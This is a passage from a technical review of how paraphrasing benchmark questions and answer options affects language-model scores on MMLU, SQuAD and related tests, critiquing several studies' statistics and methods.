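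Better wording can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. On a question about what happens at a greater depth, the model scored the correct "They slow down" (−9.9) higher than "They speed up" (−12.5). With the best wording of each option, the wrong answer, "Their speed increases" (−8.1), scored slightly higher than "Their speed decreases" (−8.2). The near-tie suggests that the model's original success depended more on phrasing than on knowledge of physics. On ARC-Easy, the small English model gained 102 correct answers under ParaEval and lost 149.

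The researchers also reworded only the correct option, and the scores rose sharply. On MMLU in English, the 1-billion model went from 33.3% to 62.5%, the 8-billion model from 41.2% to 69.6%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 53.1% to 66.0%. Janeiro and colleagues take such results as a sign that many of the models' errors come from mismatches in phrasing.

But much of the rise could come from the extra attempts. Suppose a model knew nothing and gave every wording a random score. With six wordings of the correct option and one of each of the three wrong options, a correct wording would score highest 6 times out of 9, or 67%. Real wordings of one option tend to score alike, so such a model would do worse than that, but 62.5% is still poor evidence of hidden knowledge. When every option had its best wording, the three MMLU scores rose by only about 1 point each. Janeiro and colleagues themselves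 say that all the options need rewording to avoid an optimistic bias.

The shrinking gaps between matched models are better evidence that phrasing affects the score, but they have weaknesses too. Translation can lose content, so the paired models may not have learned exactly the same things, although three AI judges gave a sample of the Spanish training text an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. People checked only 20 of the new wordings in each language, and rejected one English wording. The paraphrasing model also answered each question, and the researchers added its answer as a wording only if it was correct, which may slightly favour the correct option.

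On four large released models, ParaEval narrowed the gap between English and Spanish MMLU scores from 5.0–7.3 points to 3.2–6.7. These models were not trained on matched English and Spanish text, so part of the remaining gap is probably a real difference in ability.

Janeiro and colleagues applied the same idea to tests with open answers by adding more reference answers. On Natural Questions, the 1-billion-parameter models' exact-match scores rose from 7.0% to 9.2% in English and from 4.8% to 9.1% in Spanish. On TriviaQA, the gap between the two languages fell from 6.1 points to 2.2 for the 8-billion-parameter models. But the researchers also changed the prompt, from no solved examples to five in the model's own language, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra reference answers alone.

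### Scoring by option letter

When a model picks a letter, as in the original MMLU procedure, a rare phrasing doesn't directly lower an option's score, because the model predicts only the letter. The wording can still matter, since the model reads the options before choosing, but the ParaEval figures don't measure that effect.

Scoring a model by answer letter and scoring it by option text give very different results. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models both ways without solved examples. The models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by text on MMLU, but 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by text on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues explain that many MMLU-style questions, such as those beginning "Which of the following", make sense only when the model can see all the options, while HellaSwag asks for a natural continuation, which is what language models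 learn to produce. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, adds that scoring by text can't properly handle an option like "none of the above".

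## Rewording MMLU and other knowledge tests

Researchers can reword an MMLU question without changing the four options or the correct letter. Any change in the score then comes from how the model handles the new wording, from a faulty paraphrase or from chance. In studies that report the effect in points, most models' average scores rose or fell by about three points or less, but individual answers changed much more often.

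### Thirty-four models on six tests

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 language models on MMLU and five other multiple-choice tests: ARC-C, OpenBookQA and SciQ (science), RACE (English exams) and HellaSwag (choosing a continuation). The models ranged in size from one with 560 million parameters to Mistral Large. All except OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had downloadable weights.

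GPT-4o mini also wrote the paraphrases, five for each question, under instructions to keep the meaning and avoid negations. It refused only 31 of about 53,000 questions. Each model then received a question with its four numbered options, in their original wording and order, and had to reply with a number. The number it gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 random versions of each test, with every question in one of its six wordings (the original or one of five paraphrases). On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original test than on these mixed versions. Five had an original score within the middle half of their 1,000 scores, and one had a lower original score.

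These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. Each of the 1,000 scores is an average over roughly 14,000 questions, so the scores lie very close together. Even if the wording determined whether a model answered correctly on a fifth of the questions, the standard deviation of the 1,000 scores would be under 0.2 points. A model that lost only half a point could therefore be among the 28.

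Lunardi and colleagues call the decline significant and plot the scores of 29 of the models, leaving out the five weakest, but they don't state an average drop in points. One can't be calculated from their published averages, because the original scores cover the test questions plus a sample of training questions (5,000 for MMLU), while the 1,000 mixed versions leave out the training questions. As the paper describes it, the count of 28 is also based on these original scores, so part of the gap may come from which questions were included.

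Faulty paraphrases could account for another part. Nobody had checked the paraphrases by hand, and the researchers list such checks as future work. They argue that the paraphrases kept the meaning because the number of different answers rose steadily as wordings were added, in any order. But adding a wording can never reduce that number, and a faulty paraphrase would raise it too. GPT-4o mini also wrote the paraphrases without seeing the answer options. Some multiple-choice questions are unfinished sentences that the options complete, and GPT-4o mini was told to complete any fragment in a natural way, which could leave the options fitting badly.

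### Changed answers and stable rankings

On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings on about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the test. On most of the rest, it gave two different answers. It gave three on 1.6% to 4.8% of all questions and all four on fewer than 1%. Random variation in the models' replies can't explain these changes, because the researchers always took each model's most probable option as its answer.

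Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question.

Some of the five models whose MMLU scores held up may simply have chosen the same option number every time, in which case rewording could not change their answers. In the paper's table of scores, six of the small models scored between 22% and 27% on every test, with nearly identical figures, which is what such a model would score.

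Rewording hardly changed the order of the models. To measure this, Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed rankings. Four models form six pairs, so if rewording reverses one pair, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs. The researchers found a tau above 0.9 on all six tests, so rewording reversed at most 28 of the 561 pairs on each test.

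A high tau is easier to reach when the models differ widely in ability, as these did. Their MMLU scores ran from 22% or 23% to 81%, and no plausible rewording effect could put the weakest model above the strongest. The top four models all scored 80% or 81%, and reversing their order would change only six pairs and lower tau by about 0.02. The result supports using MMLU to tell strong models from weak ones, but it is poor evidence about which of two leading models is better.

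### Hard questions and unstable answers

A model can miss a question under every wording or only under some. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from each. (The figures here are from the October 2026 version, and papers that cite earlier versions give older ones.) The team, mostly at Meta, altered the questions of MMLU and five other multiple-choice tests in 15 ways. Three of these were paraphrases, and the others included typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt and a persona for the model to adopt.

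Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. The variance of its right and wrong answers then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

The first part is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second part is large when it gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the second part divided by the total.

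If a model correctly answers eight of ten versions of a question, pᵢ is 0.8, and the question adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the sum used to calculate the second part. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds 0, and one that it gets right half the time adds the maximum, 0.25.

If a test has three questions, with pᵢ of 1, 0.8 and 0, the average share is 0.6 and the variance of the shares, the first part, is 0.187. The second part is (0 + 0.16 + 0) / 3 = 0.053. The two parts add up to 0.24, so the brittleness score is 0.053 / 0.24, or 22%.

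Brittleness scores were about 50% for most of the six open models tested, and more than 25% for the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the six tests, MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had scores above 50%. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models now know most of the material these tests cover, so their remaining errors depend more on the form of the question.

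A model can have a high brittleness score even if its answers rarely change. Suppose it gets 98 of 100 questions right in every version and the other two right half the time. Its accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness score is 51%, because it has almost no consistent failures to count toward the first part of the score. A score above 50% on MMLU is therefore compatible with a small average drop in accuracy.

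The brittleness scores also depend on the choice of alterations, and Romanou and colleagues point out that harsher ones would automatically raise the scores. Only three of the 15 alterations were paraphrases, and these were among the mildest, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about rewording in particular. The researchers ran each version once, so any random variation in the models' replies also counts as brittleness.

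### Paraphrases compared with typing errors

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each question in three ways: by replacing words, by rearranging the sentence, and by rewording it freely. The table shows how many points accuracy fell, averaged over the six tests. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Words replaced | Sentence rearranged | Reworded freely | Typing errors |
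|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.07 | 4.28 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 4.83 | 5.66 | 4.55 | 9.32 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 81.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 7.54 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 78.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 75.71 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.04 | 9.27 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.41 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64.67 | −1.92 | −2.37 | −2.14 | 7.08 |
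| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.48 | −2.73 | −1.78 | −3.23 | 9.32 |

The summary figures for paraphrasing, 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5, are the drops under the worst of the three kinds of paraphrase. Averaged over all three, Claude lost about 0.1 points and GPT-5 about 5.0. Rearranging the sentence lowered accuracy more than replacing words did for all six models that lost accuracy under both, though the difference was always less than a point.

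Typing errors lowered every model's accuracy more than any paraphrase did. Each word had a 50% chance of being altered, so the comparison measures how well models handle heavily garbled text, not the effect of an occasional typo. On MMLU alone, typing errors lowered Claude's accuracy by about 2%.

GPT-5 is the exception among the paraphrase results, with an average loss of 5.66 points across six tests, but this may have little to do with paraphrasing itself. GPT-5 also lost about 4 points when the researchers added a persona or an emotional phrase to the prompt, and 3.7 when they put spaces around the punctuation. Its paraphrase loss varied a lot between tests, and randomly resampling the six tests gave a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for the average. The researchers ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting and treat the result as a lower bound on its performance.

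The two Llama 3.1 models did better on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may turn unusual phrasing into standard English, which is easier for a model to process. But when the prompt included solved examples, the larger model scored 3.3 to 4.3 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, instead of about 2 points higher.

These paraphrases were better checked than those in the study of 34 models. Three annotators rated a sample on a five-point scale, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues say GPT-4o reworded the question and mention no change to the options. Neither study therefore measures the effect that the ParaEval researchers found by rewording the options.

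The models' ranking was less stable here. A single alteration of any kind changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. For the three kinds of paraphrase, the rank correlation between the old and new orders averaged 0.84 to 0.89 when the prompt had no solved examples. Identical orders score 1, and swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94, so a typical paraphrase changed the order about as much as two such swaps. Three of the six models started within 6 points of one another, so small changes in their scores could reorder them.

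Letting a model reason before it answers helped only a little. In a separate experiment with typing errors, extra spaces and deleted function words, Claude's accuracy fell by 2.79 points without written reasoning and by 2.38 with it. Lunardi and colleagues had models reason five times and vote on the answer, which typically raised accuracy by less than 3% but made the models about 7% less consistent across wordings.

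### Training models to answer consistently

Choi trained small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to check their answers against a restatement of the question. The knowledge questions came from MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase per question. Unlike GPT-4o mini in the study of 34 models, these two models were given the options and the correct answer and told not to change either.

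Before any training, rewording barely changed the average score on knowledge questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 78.5% on the originals, 77.0% on Gemini's paraphrases and 79.2% on Claude's. On mathematics questions, which require several steps, it scored 59.7% on the originals, 53.8% on Gemini's paraphrases and 58.2% on Claude's. The direction of the change in the knowledge score and the size of the drop in the mathematics score therefore depended on which model wrote the paraphrases.

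The training data and the final test contain only questions on which this Llama model had mixed results. Choi measured consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, then averaging it over all questions. The published scores are logarithms of this spread. The table converts them back to points for the 470 knowledge questions in the test.

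| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |

Llama's large improvement comes partly from how Choi chose the questions. Choi picked questions on which Llama's answers had varied, and some of that variation would have disappeared with any change to the model or the prompt. Mistral's and Qwen's answers were not used to choose the questions, and their gains were much smaller. The trained models also received a different prompt, which asked for a restatement before the answer and may account for some of the gain.

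Choi concludes that training can make a small model as consistent as a much larger one, but the results on the knowledge questions don't quite support this. The trained small model had a spread of 16.2 points there, well above the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama's 10.7. On the mathematics questions, the trained Qwen model was more consistent than the larger Qwen model, but it already had been before training. Mistral's spread on mathematics rose slightly after training, from 15.1 to 16.3 points, although its accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5%.

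*Hallucination-R1* trained a model to write the paraphrases instead, rewarding it for rewordings that an AI judge accepted as equivalent and that made a small Qwen model answer incorrectly. The paper then tested the trained model's paraphrases on other models, using open-ended factual questions, and counted failures only on questions that a model had answered correctly before the rewording.

On one set of simple factual questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail on 9.9%, and at least one of five paraphrases made it fail on 26.0%. If failures had been independent across paraphrases, the second figure would have been about 41%. Failures were therefore concentrated on certain questions, which suggests that GPT-5 recalled some facts less reliably than others. The small Qwen model failed on 40.1% with one paraphrase and on 86.7% with at least one of five.

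Like the flip rates on SQuAD, these figures don't count wrong answers that become right. Trying five paraphrases also magnifies the effect of any mistakes the AI judge makes.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the difficult paraphrases and tested it on rewordings written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. The share of the simple factual questions it answered correctly under every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, and its average accuracy rose from 21.6% to 26.3%. The share it answered correctly under at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. The researchers conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable on facts it already knew, and taught it few new ones. On PopQA, a question set they had not used for training, the share correct under every wording rose from 6.1% to 10.6%.

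### Whether models memorised the original wording

Models may do better on the original questions because they memorised the exact wording in training. A drop after rewording would then be a sign of contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that this happened. Across their six tests, they found a correlation of −0.33 between release date and the number of models that did worse on the reworded versions, meaning that older tests tended to show more declines. They say the correlation is not statistically significant. With only six tests, it would have to be stronger than about −0.81 to pass the usual threshold.

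Release dates are also a weak guide to whether models saw a test in training. All six tests appeared between 2017 and 2020, before any of the 34 models, so all had time to enter the training data. MMLU is the newest of the six, and 28 models still scored lower on its paraphrases, but its release date can't show whether memorised wording explains those declines.

Faghih and colleagues argue that unstable answers can look like contamination. If a model had merely memorised the original questions, rewording them should turn some of its right answers wrong but seldom turn wrong answers right. In their tests, many wrong answers became right. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of mathematics problems. The "majority" is the verdict that the model received on most wordings of a question.

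| Test | Right on original wording | Of those, wrong by majority | Of those wrong on original, right by majority | Of those wrong on original, right on at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 20.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 5.8% | 13.5% | 44.8% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% | 48.3% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

On SimpleQA, these percentages amount to about 45 correct answers lost and 46 gained among 1,040 questions, so accuracy hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, the model lost about 18 correct answers and gained about 13 among 405 questions. On MATH-500, it had only 8 wrong answers before the rewording, so each one it corrected makes up 12.5% of the wrong answers.

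The last column is the weakest evidence in the table, because the model had several attempts at each question. Faghih and colleagues reply that an open-ended question is very hard to answer correctly by luck. That is not true of MMLU, where a model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five paraphrases right 76% of the time. The measure would wrongly count this as hidden knowledge.

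When rewording turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, it shows that the model's answers are unstable, but it doesn't rule out contamination. Memorising the original wording would add to the losses but not the gains, so the net change is the figure to check for contamination. For GPT-4.1, the net change by majority was close to zero on SimpleQA, about −1 point on TruthfulQA, −0.4 on GSM8K and −3.5 on MATH-500. Only the MATH-500 change is large, and it comes from five questions.

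The GSM8K results are less favourable when averaged over individual wordings. GPT-4.1 scored 4.3 points lower on this average than on the original questions, and all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. Faulty paraphrases could explain much of the difference, since a few bad versions of a question lower the average but are outvoted by the rest. People who checked a sample of the GSM8K paraphrases agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of them, the lowest rate of the four tests, so faulty paraphrases that passed the filter could account for a drop of several points.

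Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for a direct link between exposure and robustness on language-inference tests, not MMLU. In these tests, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Instead of paraphrasing, the researchers deleted all the nouns, deleted all the verbs or shuffled the words, and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained.

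With nouns removed from the test items, the seven language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI, an older test, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a harder one. Memorisation may explain the difference, because MNLI has been widely available for years and a model that had memorised an item might recognise it even with words missing.

A search of training data gave evidence against this. The OLMo models have a public training corpus, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for runs of 13 words from the tests. They found the first sentence or passage of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but of only 21% of MNLI items. ANLI, which had more exposed text, was less robust than MNLI. They then compared items whose text they had and had not found, in 80 combinations of model, test and alteration. The two groups differed reliably in only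 seven combinations, and not always in the same direction. Chance alone would produce about four such differences.

They also wrote new items from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026, which no model could have seen. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept the 368 on which every label matched the intended answer. Some items imitated MNLI's style, which tends to give away the answer through words such as "not", and others avoided the best-known cues of this kind. With the nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When the researchers deleted the function words that carry the cues, the advantage reversed. The models could not have memorised the new items, so the cues are the better explanation for this pattern.

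This result bears only indirectly on reworded MMLU questions. Deleting nouns tests whether a model keeps its answer when the text has lost much of its meaning, which is closer to overstability than to oversensitivity. The exposed text was also mostly source material, and reading a Wikipedia passage does not by itself teach a model the answer to a test question about it. The second sentences, which belong to the tests themselves, appeared in only 1% to 4% of the long cases.

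A direct test of memorisation would take MMLU questions whose exact text appears in a public training corpus and others whose text does not, reword both groups in the same way, and compare the drops in score. The first group should drop more if models have memorised the wording, and both should drop equally if the cause is unstable answers or faulty paraphrases. None of the three studies did this. They also did not reword both MMLU and SQuAD by the same method, which is needed to compare the two tests.

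## The same rewording applied to SQuAD and MMLU

Researchers who reworded only SQuAD or only MMLU used different programs, models and checks, so their results can't show which test's scores depend more on wording. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reworded both tests with the same tools and gave them to the same 23 language models. When they replaced words with synonyms, the average score fell by 7.72 points on MMLU and by 3.38 F1 points on SQuAD. When they rearranged sentences, the average score fell more on SQuAD (2.72 points) than on MMLU (1.64 points).

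The MMLU figure for synonyms is weaker evidence of fragility than it looks, because the researchers' program also reworded MMLU's answer options, whereas on SQuAD it had to leave the answer unchanged.

### Two ways of rewording

The team, from a Berlin university and the software company deepset, used 15,858 MMLU questions, nearly the whole dataset, and a sample of 1,000 SQuAD questions. The models ranged from a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, and included closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the researchers turned off random variation in the replies.

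For the lexical rewording, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each item as a whole. Its instructions were to replace words with synonyms that suited the context while keeping the meaning and any specialist terms. On SQuAD, this meant rewording both the passage and the question. Llama had to leave the answer's text in the passage unchanged so that a system could still copy it out.

The syntactic rewording kept the words and changed their arrangement, in four steps:

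1. Split the text into sentences, and use a grammar-analysis program to find the subject, object and other parts of each main clause.
2. Check which of eight rearrangements the sentence allows. For example, an active sentence can become passive only if it has a subject and a direct object and its main verb is not "have".
3. Pick one of the allowed rearrangements at random.
4. Give Llama the sentence, its parts and the chosen rearrangement, and have it rewrite the main clause only.

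In one MMLU question, Abraham Maslow proposes that some motives are "more imperative to survival than others", and the model must choose the approach that expresses this. In the lexical version, the motives became "motivations" that are "more crucial to existence". The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Goal-setting" became "Objective-establishing". The syntactic version put the sentence about Maslow into the passive and left all four options unchanged.

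### How far the scores fell

The table gives each model's score on the original tests and the points it lost under each kind of rewording. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Words replaced | Sentence rearranged | SQuAD F1 | Words replaced | Sentence rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 89.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 80.4 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 92.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
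| Qwen 3, 235 billion | 85.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 13.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 36.0 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Average of all 23 | 67.3 | 7.72 | 1.64 | 85.8 | 3.38 | 2.72 |

The smallest Gemma model scored about half of what random guessing would on MMLU, so it probably often replied with something other than a valid option. A third test, AMEGA, has 135 open questions about clinical cases, and another model marks the answers out of 50 per case. The average score fell by 1.25 points when the questions were reworded with synonyms and by 0.54 points with rearranged sentences.

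After the lexical rewording, the 23 models' average SQuAD scores fell by 4.2 points on exact match, 3.4 on F1 and 1.8 on semantic answer similarity (SAS), which compares meanings instead of words.

| Model | Exact match | Drop | F1 | Drop | SAS | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9 | 4.0 | 89.5 | 3.5 | 93.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82.3 | 5.1 | 92.6 | 3.5 | 95.9 | 1.9 |
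| Qwen 3, 235 billion | 71.1 | 2.1 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 92.2 | 1.2 |

Some of the lost F1 points may come from answers that are still correct. Suppose the reference answers to a question are "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and Llama left only the shorter one unchanged, rewording "movement" as "motion". A system that copied the longer phrase from the passage would have scored full marks on F1 and exact match before the rewording, but would now score 0.75 and 0. SAS gives more credit to reworded answers like this one, but it also gives more credit to wrong answers, which makes any drop look smaller. The smallest Gemma model scored 36.0 on F1 and 61.2 on SAS.

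### McNemar's test

To decide whether a model's drop could be due to chance, Kostić and colleagues used a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores every question that the model gets right both times or wrong both times. If b is the number of answers that turn from right to wrong, and c the number that turn from wrong to right, the test statistic is:

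χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If rewording had no overall effect, each changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. χ² would then exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.83 about 0.1% of the time.

If 50 answers turn wrong and 20 turn right, χ² is 30² / 70 = 12.9, which is significant at the 0.1% level. If 150 turn wrong and 120 turn right, χ² is 30² / 270 = 3.3, which is not significant at the 5% level.

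The paper gives the net drops but not b and c, though the test results limit how many answers can have switched between right and wrong. GPT-5-mini lost 40 exact matches on SQuAD's 1,000 questions, a drop that was significant at the 0.1% level, so no more than about 146 of its answers can have switched. The largest Qwen model lost 21, which was not significant at the 5% level, so at least about 115 of its answers must have switched. Some versions of the test include a correction that would shift these limits by up to a tenth. The Qwen model may therefore have been no more stable than GPT-5-mini, despite its smaller drop.

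McNemar's test can't show that a model's answers are stable. Its χ² is close to 0 whenever b and c, the numbers of answers that changed in each direction between right and wrong, are nearly equal, however large they are. In *perturber* (2026), Tran describes a library of 68 automatic text edits and reports early results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Swapping words that people often confuse left every model's accuracy almost unchanged, but about fifty answers changed for each model.

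Statistical significance also depends on the number of questions. Rearranging sentences lowered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU and its exact match on SQuAD by 1.7 points each. The MMLU drop was significant at the 0.1% level, but the SQuAD drop was not significant even at the 5% level, because 1.7 points is about 270 questions on MMLU and only 17 in the SQuAD sample. Counting significant results is therefore a poor way to compare the two tests. McNemar's test also requires answers to be scored as right or wrong, so the significance marks for SQuAD apply to exact match and not to F1.

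### Reworded answer options

"Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a model that learned the theory under that name has to infer that "Ladder of necessities" means the same thing. "Expectancy-value", one of the wrong options, is also the name of a theory, and it became "Anticipation-benefit". The researchers instructed Llama to keep specialist terms, but it didn't do so in the example they chose for their paper.

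A psychology student could probably still answer that question, because none of the other options resembles Maslow's theory. The same rewording may make other questions unanswerable. In a law question, for instance, replacing "manslaughter" with "killing" would remove the distinction the question is about.

Kostić and colleagues relied on instructions, templates and a fixed reply format to preserve the meaning, and they report no human check. The drop is large enough that many of the reworded questions could be faulty. GPT-5-mini would lose 9.3 points if the rewording made 17% of the MMLU questions unanswerable, so that it had to guess, and had no effect on the rest.

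There is no evidence that the true share is that high, but automatic synonym replacement sometimes changes a text's meaning. Tran had a language model judge whether edited texts still meant the same. It judged the meaning unchanged 74% of the time for a group of edits that includes synonyms, typing errors and dropped words, compared with 100% for formatting changes. The 74% figure mixes several kinds of edit and comes from a small set of texts, so it can't serve as an error rate for the MMLU questions. The team has published its reworded questions, so other researchers could check a sample by hand.

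Rewording answer options can change a score even when it preserves their meaning. Janeiro and colleagues found that their new wordings made right and wrong options more probable by nearly equal amounts. The remaining differences were under 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, but accuracy still changed by between −1.9 and +4.0 points.

### Rewording only the MMLU question

The drop is much smaller in most studies that keep the answer options unchanged. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek 3 to reword MMLU's questions without changing the options. For example, "The coronal suture joins the?" became "The coronal suture connects which bones?" The edits included synonyms, reordered sentences and some distracting phrases, so they were not obviously milder than those in the Berlin study.

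They were checked more carefully, however. A reasoning model from OpenAI compared every new question with its original and found problems in 1% to 2% of them, which the researchers then corrected. People also reviewed about 20% of the questions, mainly those that had scored low on an automatic measure of similarity.

Across 27 open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 2.15% on Claude's version and 1.87% on DeepSeek's. These appear to be relative changes, so 2.15% would be about 1.5 points for a model that starts at 70%. DeepSeek's questions were closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.88 against 0.83 for Claude's, and they lowered scores less. The paper still describes DeepSeek's version as the more heavily distorted one, because the researchers ran DeepSeek at a setting that allows more random variation.

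Cohen-Inger and colleagues treat a drop in score that is significant on McNemar's test as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model relies on the benchmark's particular phrasing. A faulty paraphrase, or one that is harder to read than the original, would produce the same result.

Some models appear in both the Berlin study and Brittlebench, which reworded only the questions. In the Berlin study, Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the questions and options. In Brittlebench, it lost an average of 0.8 points over MMLU and five other tests when words in the questions were replaced. Its losses were closer when sentences were rearranged, at 1.6 points in the Berlin study and 0.9 in Brittlebench. Replacing words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.1 points in the Berlin study but raised it by 2.7 points in Brittlebench.

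Some evidence points the other way. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points on two sets of ARC science questions, although the options were unchanged. Mistral-7B-Instruct dropped the most, from 84% to 74% on the easier set. But the two models tested also wrote the paraphrases. Each has about 7 billion parameters, and models of that size are more likely than GPT-4o or Claude to change a question's meaning by accident.

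The reworded options, and faults in them, are therefore the most likely source of most of the 7.72 points. To test this, researchers would need to reword the questions alone, the options alone, and both, using the same program and models. None of these studies did so.

### Points, errors and chance

Accuracy on MMLU and F1 on SQuAD measure different things, so comparing raw point drops can mislead even when the rewording is equally fair to both tests. There are at least two other ways to express a drop, and they give different results.

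One way to compare the drops is to measure how much the shortfall from a perfect score grows. GPT-5-mini's MMLU score fell 9.3 points from 80.0, which raised its error rate from 20.0% to 29.3%, an increase of 47%. Its SQuAD score fell 3.5 points from 89.5, which raised its shortfall from 10.5 to 14.0 points, an increase of 33%.

The other is to allow for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of MMLU's questions and guesses at random on the others. Its accuracy is then:

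accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

Rewording lowers GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 80.0% to 70.7%, which lowers k from 73% to 61%. The model loses about 17% of what it seemed to know, which is the 9.3 lost points divided by the 55 points it originally scored above chance. On SQuAD, random guessing earns only about 4 F1 points, so the same calculation gives a loss of about 4%.

| GPT-5-mini | MMLU, words replaced | SQuAD F1, words replaced | MMLU, sentence rearranged | SQuAD F1, sentence rearranged |
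|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 9.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Growth of the shortfall | 47% | 33% | 9% | 23% |
| Share of above-chance score lost | 16.9% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

MMLU looks more fragile than SQuAD on all three scales when words are replaced with synonyms, by a factor of 1.4 to 4 depending on the scale. When sentences are rearranged, SQuAD looks more fragile on two of the scales, and the tests are about equal on the third.

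GPT-5-mini is slightly atypical. Across all 23 models, the average shortfall was 32.7 points on MMLU and 14.2 on SQuAD. Synonym replacement increased both shortfalls by 24%. Rearranging sentences increased the shortfall by 5% on MMLU and 19% on SQuAD.

Growth of the shortfall is more useful for estimating how many more mistakes to expect, and the share of above-chance score is better for estimating how much of a model's knowledge depends on familiar wording. Neither removes the difference in scoring, since F1 gives partial credit and accuracy doesn't. GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points on exact match, which is all-or-nothing like accuracy. But exact match can also mark correct answers wrong because of how they are phrased, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy either.

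The evidence so far doesn't clearly show that MMLU is more sensitive to rewording than SQuAD. MMLU scores drop more only when a program rewrites the options, and that difference shrinks or disappears when the shortfall is compared instead.

### Synonyms against rearranged sentences

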